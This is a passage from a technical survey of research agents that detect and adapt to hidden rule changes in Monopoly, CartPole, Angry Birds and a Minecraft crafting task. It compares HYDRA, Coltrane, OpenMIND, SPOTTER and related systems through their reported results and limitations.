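*A multi-agent simulator for generating novelty in Monopoly* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2021) presented GNOME, the program that ran the games. The agent under test plays against three opponents with hand-written strategies that never adapt. The board has 40 spaces, and players collect $200 each time they pass Go, the starting space.

Kejriwal and Thomas released examples to the agent teams showing that small changes to Monopoly can have indirect effects. A player on Park Place can normally reach Boardwalk, two spaces ahead, by rolling two ones, but adding a third die makes this impossible. Stretching a tax space over five spaces makes it wise to hold more cash, because a player may pay the $200 tax several times in one lap. Stretching a street in the same way makes it worth buying at a high price. Turning every street except Boardwalk and Park Place green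 leaves only two color groups. If different players then own Boardwalk and Park Place and neither will sell, the $200 that players collect for passing Go can keep everyone solvent, and the game may never end.

Thai and colleagues illustrate three further types of change:

- *Action:* players may stay in jail for as long as they like, but while they do, they pay the bank a fee each time they receive rent.
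- *Interaction:* players may lend each other money, as Ben did to Ann.
- *Relation:* players must improve a color group evenly, or the simulator removes the new building at the end of the move.

### From a wrong prediction to a new plan

The agent of Thai and colleagues keeps a knowledge base of the game's actions, with their preconditions and effects. It also has inertia rules, which state that anything no action has changed stays as it was. From these it predicts the next state of the board. When its turn comes around again, it compares the prediction with the actual board and with the moves that the simulator reports. It looks for four main signs of a change:

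1. A player performs an action that isn't in the knowledge base, such as choosing to stay in jail.
2. An action fails although its preconditions hold. For example, a player owns a whole color group and has enough cash, but can't build on it.
3. An action succeeds although a precondition doesn't hold, as when a player builds without owning the whole group.
4. The board changes without an action to explain it. Under the even-building rule, a new house disappears although nobody sold it, which contradicts the inertia rules.

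The agent labels the first three as action novelties and the fourth as a relation novelty. These labels are coarse. For example, if the payment for passing Go changed, players' cash would also differ from the prediction and no action would explain the difference, so the published procedure would label the new payment a relation novelty.

The agent then looks for the cause with *answer set programming*, a logic language in which a solver takes facts and rules and finds every set of conclusions consistent with them. Several modules can run in parallel, each searching the possible values of one quantity, such as the jail fine. If exactly one value fits the observed board and it differs from the old one, the agent stores the new value.

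When the game gains a new action, the agent adds it to its list of actions, along with any preconditions and effects it has discovered, rather than just updating a number. Thai and colleagues assume the agent will discover these preconditions and effects by interacting with the game, but they don't work through a case like the loan, where an important effect comes several turns later.

Finally, the agent replans by simulating several short continuations of each possible move under the updated rules and averaging the results. It keeps the continuations short because Monopoly branches quickly, and this also limits the damage if it has inferred the new rule incorrectly. To estimate what happens afterward, it simulates a simplified game without purchases or trades, then adds the value of its property and the rent it could earn by completing a color group.

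### The third-party test

The simulator's developers tested this agent on more than 60 hidden changes, over 20 of each type, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. Easy changes to actions gave the agent a new action without preconditions. The agent could discover medium ones by watching other players, while hard ones applied only in specific circumstances that it might have to seek out.

Thai and colleagues report the agent's wins relative to a baseline agent that won 65% of its games. Multiplying their figures by 65% gives these win rates:

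| Type of change | Trials correctly detected | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, easy | 100% | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| Action, medium | 100% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Action, hard | 100% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Interaction, easy | 100% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| Interaction, medium | 100% | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Interaction, hard | 100% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Relation, easy | 100% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
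| Relation, medium | 100% | 86.0% | 79.2% |
| Relation, hard | 80% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

The agent raised no false alarms. It missed a fifth of the hard relation changes because some appear only after a rare event, such as a player completing the expensive green color group, which may not happen in a whole tournament.

Thai and colleagues conclude that their agent handles these novelties perfectly. The detection scores nearly support this, but the win rates are harder to interpret. All nine groups of tournaments began with the ordinary game, so their win rates before the change should be similar, yet they range from 79.2% to 97.6%. No group's win rate moved by more than seven points after the change, and the same unexplained variation could account for differences of this size.

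The team's internal experiment is better evidence that handling novelty helped, because it compared the same planner with and without the novelty-handling component. With the component, the agent won 83.2% of games after action changes, 89.6% after interaction changes and 81.9% after relation changes. Without it, the planner never updated its rules but still won 76.4%, 72.5% and 68.5%, so the component added between 7 and 17 percentage points.

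For the external test, the team also replaced answer set programming with Python code that used the simulator, because the solver could take very long and a game of Monopoly can go on indefinitely. The scores therefore support the overall design, but the test didn't cover the logical search at its center.

### The planning agent of 2021

An overlapping team had entered a simpler agent in an earlier evaluation. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave it only a one-step lookahead, because a single roll or trade can overturn a long plan and the evaluators allowed at most three hours per game. The agent considers each possible move, rules out those that risk bankruptcy, and picks the one that leads to the state with the highest value:

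$$V(s) = M_{\text{assets}} + R_s + R_l + M_{\text{monopoly}}$$

$M_{\text{assets}}$ is the value of the agent's unmortgaged property. $R_s$ is the rent it expects to collect minus the rent it expects to pay over the next five turns, given the odds of landing on each space. $R_l$ is a similar estimate for five laps of the board, but with every property equally likely to be landed on. $M_{\text{monopoly}}$ is the rent the agent could earn by completing and developing its most promising color group, halved for each property it still lacks. A group that could bring in $1,000 counts as $500 if one property is missing and $250 if two are.

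The formula takes prices, rents, dice odds and color-group sizes from the agent's current model of the game. When the agent detects a new value, it enters that value and keeps playing the same way.

The evaluators tested the agent on three categories from the 2019 list: class novelty (CN), such as a new kind of property or action; attribute novelty (AN), such as a different rent or mortgage rate; and representation novelty (RN), such as properties in new positions or color groups. The detection figures are shares of correctly detected trials.

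| Change | Detected | Best competitor | Win rate | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN-easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN-medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN-hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN-easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN-medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN-hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| RN-easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
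| RN-medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| RN-hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

On hard representation changes, the agent detected only 32% of the novelties but won 81.6% of its games, a higher share than in ordinary Monopoly. On hard class changes, it detected 48% and won 28.9%, close to the 25% expected if all four players were equally good. This was the only condition in which a competitor won more games than the agent, although that competitor detected half as many changes.

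If every trial had about the same number of changed games, these averages limit what the agent's win rate could have been in trials where it detected the change correctly and in trials where it didn't. On CN-hard, it detected the change correctly in 48% of trials. Even if all its wins came from those trials, it won at most 28.9/48, or 60%, of the games in them, well below its normal 76.5%. On RN-hard, it detected the change correctly in 32% of trials. Even if it won every game in those, it must have won at least (81.6 − 32)/68, or 73%, of the games in the other trials, which is close to its normal rate.

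*An Architecture for Novelty Handling in a Multi-Agent Stochastic Environment* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reported external win rates of 54.97% for class changes, 75.47% for attribute changes and 78.22% for representation changes. These are exactly the averages of the win rates in the 2021 table, so both papers evidently draw on the same test and the later one isn't independent confirmation. The 2022 paper's detection rates are lower, at 31%, 72% and 23%, which suggests that they were calculated differently.

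### Why detection and performance come apart

The formula suggests a likely explanation for the two rows. Only $R_s$ depends on where a property is on the board, so moving properties affects just one of the four terms. The last term works for color groups of any size. But a new kind of object or action may have consequences that no term measures, and detecting the change doesn't add one that does. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues couldn't check such explanations because the evaluators hadn't revealed the changes.

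*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) describes an agent that stores the game's facts and rules as a graph and treats any unexpected link as a novelty. The agent detected 73.8% of the evaluators' hidden changes and raised no false alarms. Its win rate didn't always fall when it missed a change, so Peng and colleagues suspect that some of the missed changes didn't require new behavior. In the terms of Boult and colleagues, these would be managed novelties that the agent ignored.

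An agent can also recover from a rule change without detecting it. In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues either raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut the rent of some to zero. Two reinforcement learning agents, one with the graph and one without, had been winning about 48% of games against a rule-based opponent. Their win rates fell to about 25% after the change, then rose to about 50% with further training. The agent with the graph recovered faster. Neither agent used a detector, because the experimenters resumed training after the change.

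The win rate also depends on how a change affects the game. Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, measured this with an agent that never adapted. In tournaments of 10,000 games, it won 69% under ordinary rules. When players received $1,000 for passing Go, its wins fell by about a fifth, perhaps because the extra cash saved its opponents from bankruptcy. When players lost $500 for passing Go, its wins rose by about 5%. A rule that suspended rent unless the property's owner was in jail cut its wins by 99.9%, to about seven games in 10,000. Some of this drop may come from games that nobody won, since players rarely go bankrupt if they don't pay rent.

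To separate these effects, researchers can run the same agent on the same change with its novelty handling switched on and off. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues did this for their agent Coltrane in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, using 11 changes they chose themselves and playing 100 games per change in each condition. Coltrane won 484 of 1,100 games with detection off and 545 with it on. Two changes account for 43 of the 61 extra wins, and only these two had a statistically significant effect individually. One cut the price of the red properties to a quarter and raised their rent tenfold, and the other stretched Boardwalk over ten spaces. Both created an opportunity that an agent could exploit only if it knew about the change.

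When Boardwalk and Park Place swapped positions, Coltrane detected and characterized the change perfectly but won 40 games instead of 45. The five-game difference could easily be chance, but nothing suggests that the knowledge helped. In the evaluators' own test with hidden changes, Coltrane reported a novelty in 66% of the changed games and won 51.8% of its games after the change, compared with 50.0% before.

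### How much the designers supplied

In their 2022 paper, Thai, Shen and colleagues describe building a separate detection component for each type of novelty, such as a changed jail fine or a changed cost of freeing a mortgaged property. When a player pays to leave jail and the balance is wrong, the component written for that case identifies the cause. The agent discovers the new fine by itself, but its designers decided in advance that the fine might change. If no component covers a change, the agent may notice that something is wrong but has no hypothesis to test.

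Neither Thai paper addresses this objection directly, but both partly answer it. The modules all use the code the agent already needs to predict the effects of its actions, with two edits. One lets the quantity in question vary, and the other requires predictions to match observations. New modules therefore take little work to write. The 2023 paper also emphasizes that the evaluators hid all information about the novelties from the team, so no module could have been written for a specific change in the test.

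The evaluators kept the test changes secret, but the builders knew the novelty categories and had a public set of example changes. The evaluators also periodically released a few changes from past tests to help teams improve before the next round. The near-perfect detection scores of 2023 show that the team's methods covered the evaluators' changes well, but not how the agent would do on changes outside the understanding of Monopoly that the team and the evaluators shared. The external test also didn't score characterization, which is what the modules are for, and the agent can detect a new action without them.

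The Thai papers do acknowledge other limits. The 2022 version can't explicitly handle several changes at once, because it may be unable to tell which one caused a discrepancy. It also never explores to find changes. An agent that has built a hotel is usually winning and has no reason to sell it, so it won't discover a new rule about selling. The 2023 version doesn't model opponents' strategies, so it can't explicitly detect when those strategies change.

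Other teams tried to rely less on prepared cases. Peng and colleagues' graph-based agent includes a procedure that can add or remove a rule's preconditions, or create a new rule, until the agent's predictions match what it observes. After a few examples from ordinary Monopoly, the procedure predicted the next state much better than random guessing, but it still made errors, and the team had not yet used the learned rules for retraining.

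Coltrane generates many hypotheses and prefers those that require the smallest change to its model. If the price of Boardwalk doubles, its hypotheses include a price change for Boardwalk alone, for its color group or for the whole board, with or without doubled rents. For changes to the board's layout, it sometimes keeps thousands of hypotheses. In the early version, however, the designers chose which aspects of Monopoly could vary, including dice, cards, prices, colors and the layout.

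Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) say in *Coltrane* that a later version works "without any domain-specific anticipation of the novelty". It starts from an ordinary program that describes how the game works and searches for changes to it. This answers much of the objection, since the designers no longer need to list what might change. But the search still starts with the terms used in that program. Changing a jail fine takes one edit to a number, whereas Ann's loan takes several additions at once, so a search that favors small changes will try many other explanations before the loan.

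## 2020–2025: agents that repair their model in physics and crafting games

*Model repair* means revising the parts of an agent's domain model that no longer predict what the agent observes, and keeping the rest. A search that favors small edits suits physics games better than it suits Ann's loan. When a cart becomes heavier or gravity gets stronger, only one number in the model is wrong, even if many predictions depend on it.

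One example is HYDRA, an agent that Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski, Roni Stern and colleagues built under SAIL-ON and describe in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter account of the same approach. HYDRA plays a research version of Angry Birds, a three-dimensional CartPole in which it can push the cart in four directions, and a crafting task in Minecraft. In the crafting task, as Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe it in *NovelGym*, the agent breaks trees into logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and combines these with other materials to make a pogo stick.

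### A model of continuous change

In Monopoly nothing happens between moves, so a model only has to list what each action does. A pole on a cart keeps falling while the agent decides. HYDRA's designers therefore wrote its models in PDDL+, a planning language that adds two kinds of entry to the agent's actions. An *event* happens at an instant, such as a ball bouncing off a hard surface. A *process* changes quantities continuously for as long as its preconditions hold. The movement process in CartPole comes to this:

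- preconditions: the system is ready and hasn't failed;
- effects: the cart's position changes at the rate given by its velocity, and its velocity at the rate given by its acceleration. The same holds for the pole's angle, and the clock advances.

HYDRA simulates this process in steps of 0.02 seconds and looks for pushes that keep the pole up for 200 steps. It normally finds a plan in under a second. Its models also contain assumed values for things it can't observe, such as a gravity of 9.8 and 10 life points for a pig in Angry Birds.

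PDDL+ is deterministic, but the games include random outcomes, such as the number of logs a felled tree yields. HYDRA assumes it will get the maximum and makes a new plan if it gets too few.

### Scoring the mismatch

After HYDRA carries out a plan $\pi$, it simulates the same plan in its domain model $D$ and compares the predicted states with the observed trajectory $\tau$. The *inconsistency score* is

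$$C(\pi, D, \tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_i \gamma^i \,\lVert S(\tau)[i] - S(\pi, D)[i] \rVert,$$

where $S(\tau)[i]$ is the $i$-th observed state, $S(\pi, D)[i]$ is the $i$-th predicted state and $|\tau|$ is the length of the trajectory. The double bars stand for the distance between the two states. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later states less weight, because small errors in sensing and rounding build up over time. It also gives less weight to a real change whose effects appear late.

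Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the first three states differ by 0, 0.01 and 0.03. The score is (0 + 0.009 + 0.0243)/3, or about 0.011. This is above the CartPole threshold of 0.009, so HYDRA would report a novelty and start a repair.

The other games need different scores because their models are less accurate. In Angry Birds, HYDRA adds 50 points for every pig that survives in the simulation but not in the game, or the reverse, plus the difference in the bird's maximum height. The threshold is 10, and HYDRA acts only if the mismatch lasts more than three episodes in a row. In the crafting task, it mainly counts differences in the number of objects, with a threshold of 2. The designers set all these thresholds by hand after looking at ordinary games.

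Two further monitors check for changes that the score may miss. One is a classifier that reports any object it can't confidently assign to a known type. It mistook a new orange bird for a red one, but this did no harm because HYDRA could still play. The other is a neural network that predicts the reward for each shot in Angry Birds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its prediction errors rated 0.91 for distinguishing ordinary shots from shots without gravity, but only 0.53 for detecting a storm that pushes birds off course.

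### Searching for a repair

Each of HYDRA's edits raises or lowers one number in the model by a fixed step. The designers chose which numbers it can edit and the size of each step. In CartPole, it can edit 14 numbers, including gravity, the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and the strength of a push in each direction. Each can go up or down, so there are 28 possible edits.

The search works as follows:

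1. Start with the unchanged model.
2. Take the most promising repair found so far and extend it by each possible edit in turn.
3. Simulate the old plan in each edited model and compute the inconsistency score against the observed trajectory.
4. Rank the repairs by a combination of their score and their number of edits, so that simple ones come first.
5. Stop when a repair brings the score below the threshold, and use the edited model from then on.

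HYDRA accepts a repair because it explains a past episode. The next episode tests the repair, and if the predictions fail again, HYDRA starts another search.

The number of possible repairs grows very fast with the number of steps from the original model. With 28 possible edits, about 36 million repairs are exactly nine steps away. Mohan and colleagues therefore added a *focused* search, which changes only one number, in one direction, and so has 28 repairs to consider at nine steps. In the test with a heavier cart, the focused search took 1.34 seconds on average and the full search took 19 seconds.

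Their justification comes from the diagnosis of faulty machines, where two simultaneous failures are much less likely than one if parts fail independently. But a single cause can require several edits. One example from the editing language of Molineaux and colleagues is the limited budget for pushing in CartPole, which was one change to the game but took four edits to the model.

### A cart ten times as heavy

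In the main CartPole test, the mass of the cart rose from 1 to 10, and the search used the resulting gap between predicted and actual motion. If we ignore the pole's pull on the cart and just add its mass of 0.1, a push of 10 accelerates the changed cart at 10/10.1, or 0.99, while the old model predicts 10/1.1, or 9.09.

| Cart mass in the model | Edits | Predicted acceleration | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
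| 1 | 0 | 9.09 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.76 | 3.77 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.96 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The first edit removes more than half of the error and the last removes hardly any, so a high threshold could stop the search at a mass of 8 or 9. In one actual repair, HYDRA added 9.0 to the cart's mass, the exact correction, and left the other listed numbers unchanged. The score fell to 0.0067561, below the threshold of 0.009. In some trials, HYDRA needed several repairs after different episodes, each bringing the mass closer to its true value.

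Mohan and colleagues emphasize that people can read such a repair and see how it affected the agent. A readable repair may still be wrong about the cause. In the simplified calculation, reducing the push from 10 to 1 and leaving the mass alone gives an acceleration of 1/1.1, or 0.91. That is closer to the true acceleration than the result from a cart mass of 9, and it also takes nine edits. Both explanations lead to similar pushes, so the agent may play well with either, but an engineer who read "weaker motor" would look for the fault in the wrong place.

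### HYDRA's results

The CartPole test had 10 trials of 30 episodes each, and the cart became heavier after the seventh episode. Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two deep Q-networks, one of which kept learning after the change. All four played almost perfectly at first. The heavier cart cut the planners' rewards to about 40% of the maximum and the networks' to about 20%. HYDRA was back near 100% in as few as six episodes, while the network that kept learning took 300 episodes to reach about 40%.

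This comparison shows the value of a good model as well as of repair. HYDRA began with the equations of motion and a list of 14 numbers that might have changed, including the one that had. The planner without repair is the fairer baseline, and it kept performing poorly.

HYDRA's performance after other changes to CartPole varied:

| Change | HYDRA's performance |
|---|---|
| Push two or four times as strong | Fell by 80–90%, then perfect within a few episodes |
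| Pole three or four times as long | Fell, then largely recovered |
| Gravity raised to 20 | No significant drop and no repairs |
| Gravity raised to 40 | Slightly worse, with one attempted repair in 30% of trials |
| Gravity raised to 80 | Never recovered, despite repeated repairs |

At a gravity of 20, the inconsistency score was too low to trigger a repair. That score is HYDRA's only detector in CartPole, so HYDRA also failed to detect that gravity had doubled. Its performance did not suffer, which fits the earlier finding that a wrong value for gravity seldom changes which push is best, but the failure would still count as a miss in SAIL-ON's detection scores. At a gravity of 80, no repair can help because the pushes are too weak to control the pole.

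Repair was slower in Angry Birds. When gravity increased, birds fell short of their targets and HYDRA's performance dropped. It recovered by the 28th episode, 21 episodes after the change, but the delay varied greatly among the five trials. Repair may be slower partly because each edit in this model changes gravity by only 0.1, so doubling it takes 98 edits, compared with about 10 in CartPole.

In the crafting task, trees began to yield two, three or five times as many logs, which gave the agent an opportunity to score higher. HYDRA updated its model after one episode, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000 because it needed fewer actions. An agent that looked only for falling scores could have missed this change.

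HYDRA can also adapt without repairing its model. In one Angry Birds level, hitting the lower pig first brings down a platform whose debris shields the other pig. HYDRA normally takes the easier shot first, so it began to lose every game. A simple rule that moves the first task to the end of the list raised its success rate to about 50%. The rule contains no information about platforms or debris. The success rate went no higher because the remaining shot is difficult and HYDRA has only two birds.

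### OpenMIND and general tactics

*OpenMIND*, a 2021 presentation by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, describes an agent that relies much more on such rules. The agent is also a planner, and it looks for hypotheses when a plan fails or an unfamiliar kind of object appears. It turns each broad hypothesis into one it can test. If the hypothesis is that a new object is a useful tool, for example, the agent can compare how much effort it takes to break a block with and without the object.

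Its hypotheses change operators or goals in ways that don't depend on the game:

- Prefer an operator with a particular object, such as an axe for breaking trees.
- Avoid an object with which an action keeps failing, such as a block that won't break.
- Pursue an extra goal first, such as making an axe.
- Assume that the agent's information is distorted, for example that a crafting recipe appears rotated, and try to undo the distortion.
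- Remove whatever is new, such as a fence around the trees, and then return to the original plan.
- If nothing looks new but the usual goal makes no sense, do anything.

Musliner and colleagues illustrate the last tactic with a game of Angry Birds in which the agent sees no pigs but the game isn't over, so it shoots at anything. The evaluators never introduced new goals, but here the agent has to replace its own goal because it can't see any pigs to destroy.

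The axe shows why testing matters. Having an axe reduces the effort of breaking trees, but making one takes more effort than it can save in a single game. A good agent therefore uses an axe if it already has one but doesn't make one from a recipe.

Musliner and colleagues describe the results at months 12 and 18 of the program as generally improving. Their main lesson is that simple edits to operators, made without knowledge of the particular game, routinely changed behavior in effective ways. They add that an agent can handle some novelties without an explanatory model, and that a little randomness would have helped with some obstacles even if the agent had detected nothing.

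When the team removed a partly random detector from its Angry Birds agent, false alarms fell, but so did the share of correctly detected trials. Chance can produce this effect. Suppose an agent raises an alarm at random in 2% of levels, and each trial has 15 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. The probability that it raises no alarm in the ordinary levels is $0.98^{15}$, or 0.74, and the probability that it raises at least one in the changed levels is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 0.87. It would do both in 64% of trials, and so score 0.64 for correct detection without looking at the game. Only its false-alarm score of 0.26 would show that something is wrong.

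OpenMIND could not hypothesize that an action's effects had changed, for example that a tree now yielded more than one log. Musliner and colleagues left this to future work. HYDRA could easily make this kind of edit to its model, but it had no general tactic for removing an obstacle that the model didn't cover.

### Coltrane's editable programs

Coltrane, the agent that generates many explanations for each surprise in Monopoly, can edit its model in more ways than either. The company Charles River Analytics describes it in *Open-World AI* as a SAIL-ON project with researchers from MIT. An early version of Coltrane represents knowledge as layers of small probabilistic programs, each of which generates the layer below. For dice, a program at the top generates types of dice, each type generates a distribution over faces, and that distribution generates rolls.

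Coltrane keeps only a few explicit hypotheses in each layer and allows that all of them may be false. Bayes' rule can't assess that possibility, because it compares hypotheses by how well each predicts the data, and "none of these" makes no specific prediction. Coltrane instead uses statistical tests to check whether the data are too improbable under every current hypothesis. If they are, it makes small changes to the hypotheses and tests the new versions.

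The agent then plans with what it has inferred so far, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method repeatedly picks a promising line of play, extends it by a move, plays on quickly to estimate the outcome and updates its estimates for the earlier moves. Loyall and colleagues guide the search with rules of thumb built from the parts of the model that the agent can edit, so a preference for profitable color groups adjusts automatically when rents change.

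In the crafting task, Coltrane represents each action by its preconditions and effects. It can change an effect or create a special version of an action, such as breaking a tree while holding an axe. The team tested it on eight changes to the game that they chose themselves, and measured the average score over the last 10 games. In the ordinary game, that average was 173,000.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
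| Agent starts with an axe | 178,000 |
| Axes lie on the ground | 171,000 |
| Agent has a recipe for an axe | 163,000 |
| Trees yield more logs | 173,000 |
| Recipes appear rotated | 169,000 |
| Some oaks become jungle trees, which make rubber cheaper | 62,000 |
| Fences surround the trees | 0 |
| Outer walls consist of a different block | 0 |

Coltrane had a perfect detection score for all eight. It failed on the fences because it moved by using a game command to teleport to its destination. The new walls should have made no difference, but they contain many blocks, and Coltrane's planner apparently ran out of time considering them all. Goel and colleagues give a similar example of an irrelevant novelty, the height of a lamp in a room that a robot has to vacuum.

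In the evaluators' tests with hidden changes, Coltrane detected 64% of the novelties and made a pogo stick in 34% of the changed games. Loyall and colleagues report that the 2025 version could recover its earlier performance, and sometimes exceed it, in both an external evaluation and their own demonstrations.

### NovPhy: eight changes in five physical situations

These agents faced different changes under different conditions, so their scores don't show which design is best. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is a more systematic test in Angry Birds, although the 11 agents tested didn't include HYDRA, OpenMIND or Coltrane. It combines eight novelties, one from each level of SAIL-ON's hierarchy, with five physical situations. The player has to destroy a target with one force or several, roll or slide an object into it, or make something fall on it. In the changed levels, the ordinary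 solution no longer works, and the player has to deal with the novelty to succeed.

Each agent played 40 trials for each of the 40 combinations, and each trial had 1 to 40 ordinary levels followed by 40 changed ones. The 47 human participants, none of them experienced at Angry Birds, played only four changed levels per trial. The table shows the pass rate over the second half of the changed levels.

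| Change | People | DQN | DQN Adapt | Datalab | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new color | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| A rising air current becomes stronger | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| The slingshot is on the right | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
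| Gravity is inverted | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The air current pushes down | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A storm begins after the first bird | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

DQN is a deep Q-network that stopped learning before the trials. DQN Adapt adds a component that learns how to respond to a change, and the experimenters told it when the change occurred. Datalab is a planner with six fixed strategies. The random agent releases the bird from random positions.

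People detected the change correctly in 96% of trials, usually in the first changed level. Datalab, the best of the four agents that had to detect changes for themselves, did so in about 45%. In most combinations, people passed more than 80% of their last two levels. DQN Adapt did better than people with the magnetic objects, but only after many more attempts.

The two most lopsided rows have the same cause. The testbed supplies a trajectory planner that calculates how to hit a chosen target under ordinary conditions, and the learning agents aim with it. If the slingshot moves to the other side or gravity points upward, every shot they can choose is wrong. DQN Adapt therefore can't learn a better shot, even though it can learn that its shots fail. The random agent chose release points directly, so it beat all the others under inverted gravity, although it passed only 3% of levels.

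### When no edit describes the change

Model repair has the same weakness. None of HYDRA's 14 numbers for CartPole represents wind. Suppose a wind pushes the cart to the right with a force of 4, as in the earlier analysis of CartPole. HYDRA's full search could reproduce the resulting forces, 14 to the right and 6 to the left, by strengthening the right push and weakening the left push in eight edits. This wrong explanation would predict the effects of those two actions well, but the cart would still drift to the right when the agent pushed it forward, which no change to the push strengths could explain. The focused search couldn't correct both sideways pushes, since it changes only one number at a time.

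HYDRA might therefore detect the wind repeatedly without ever being able to describe it, or adopt a description that works only until it tries something else. Its edits can represent inverted gravity in Angry Birds, but going from 9.8 to −9.8 takes 196 steps of 0.1, which may be too many to search in practice.

Each team handles this limit differently. OpenMIND's tactics partly avoid the need for a description, since an agent can break a fence or avoid a troublesome block without knowing what either is for. These tactics work on new obstacles that the agent can remove or avoid, but they don't help with wind or inverted gravity, where the agent has to work out new shots or pushes.

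Coltrane makes the space of edits infinite and searches the nearest part first. Loyall and colleagues argue that novelty in an existing domain usually consists of fairly small changes and seldom requires entirely new concepts. That may be true of the changes evaluators write for a game, since they also start from its existing code, but elsewhere it's an assumption. A larger space also takes longer to search, and Coltrane's failure with the new walls shows that even an irrelevant change can use up the available time.

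Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that HYDRA depends on hand-picked numbers and can't change the structure of its model. They planned to let it add, remove and modify preconditions and effects, and add or remove whole actions, events and processes. They say success can't be guaranteed in general, because a novelty can have arbitrary effects. The planned edits could describe wind as a new process that changes the cart's velocity, a quantity HYDRA already has, but they couldn't describe a budget for pushing, which also needs a new quantity.

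## 2021–2025: agents that learn the actions and dynamics their model lacks

HYDRA could adjust the numbers in its model, but that can't supply an action the model lacks entirely. An agent can still discover what works by trial and error, but reinforcement learning alone is slow, because the agent may have to relearn the whole task when one step changes. Researchers therefore had a planner do as much of the task as it could and used reinforcement learning only where the planner couldn't find a plan. The learner only has to reach a state from which the planner can plan the rest of the way to the goal. If the agent stores what it learned as a new operator, later plans can include it without further practice.

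### A ball in front of the door

Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020), in *SPOTTER*, tested this approach on a grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. The agent has to pick up a key and unlock the door, but a ball lies directly in front of it. The planner has operators for going to an object, picking it up, putting it down and using the key. Its operator for putting something down leaves open whether the object now blocks something else. No sequence of operators therefore guarantees a clear door, and the planner finds no plan. The agent then proceeds as follows:

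1. It moves around at random, using low-level actions that the planner ignores, such as stepping forward and turning. After each step, the planner looks for a plan from the new state.
2. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball out of the way, and the planner finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
3. The agent works backward through this plan to find the fewest facts it needs at the start, including free hands and an unblocked door. These facts become the effects of a candidate operator.
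4. A reinforcement learner practices reaching a state in which those facts hold.
5. The agent looks for preconditions, meaning sets of facts from which the learner reliably succeeds, and adds the finished operator to its domain model.

SPOTTER learned to clear the door within 20,000 episodes, while three ordinary reinforcement learners needed 800,000 to a million. Those learners eventually outperformed SPOTTER, because splitting a task at fixed subgoals doesn't always give the shortest solution. In the next puzzle, the agent had to get past the same obstacle to reach a square in the far room. SPOTTER reused its new operator to plan immediately, without any more learning.

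The example operator that Sarathy and colleagues print is much more complicated than "move the ball". It has more than 140 preconditions, most of which specify whether the agent is facing, or in the same room as, particular numbered objects. It also requires the agent to be holding the key already. More practice produces more general versions. In a longer run, a single learner generated 9,049 sets of preconditions for the same policy, and later sets with fewer conditions replaced nearly all the earlier ones.

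Even a general version stops working if the door moves by one cell, because the policy is a table that assigns actions to particular cells. The planner's vocabulary has no terms for positions, so the operator can't list the door's position as a precondition.

### From a failed plan to a new operator

RAPid-Learn, the method of Goel and colleagues, handles a different failure, in which the planner finds a plan but one of its operators doesn't work. In their version of the crafting task, the agent normally gets rubber by using a tree tap in front of a tree. Then a new rubber tree appears, and the agent can get rubber only by placing the tap in front of it. The simulator adds two actions to the agent's list, one for approaching the rubber tree and one for placing the tap. The agent deals with the change in these steps:

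1. The planner produces its usual plan, in which the agent makes a tap, extracts rubber and crafts the pogo stick.
2. The agent carries out the operator for extracting rubber, but no rubber appears in its inventory.
3. It lists the states worth reaching. In these, it either has the rubber or has achieved the effects of a later operator that needs it.
4. It practices. Each episode follows the plan up to the failed operator, and then the agent tries low-level actions. It favors the new actions and the failed operator, and sometimes goes to the rubber tree first, on the assumption that whatever is new caused the failure.
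5. It ends up with a policy: stand one block away from the rubber tree, place the tap next to the tree and extract the rubber.

During practice, the agent receives the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1000 & \text{for a listed state from which a plan to the goal exists,} \\ -350 & \text{for a listed state from which no plan exists,} \\ -1 & \text{for any other step.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty of 350 would apply, for example, if the agent got the rubber but had used up wood it needed for the pogo stick. Including the effects of later operators lets the agent skip steps. In another test, breaking a tree no longer yields logs, but the agent can scrape planks directly from the tree and resume its plan from there.

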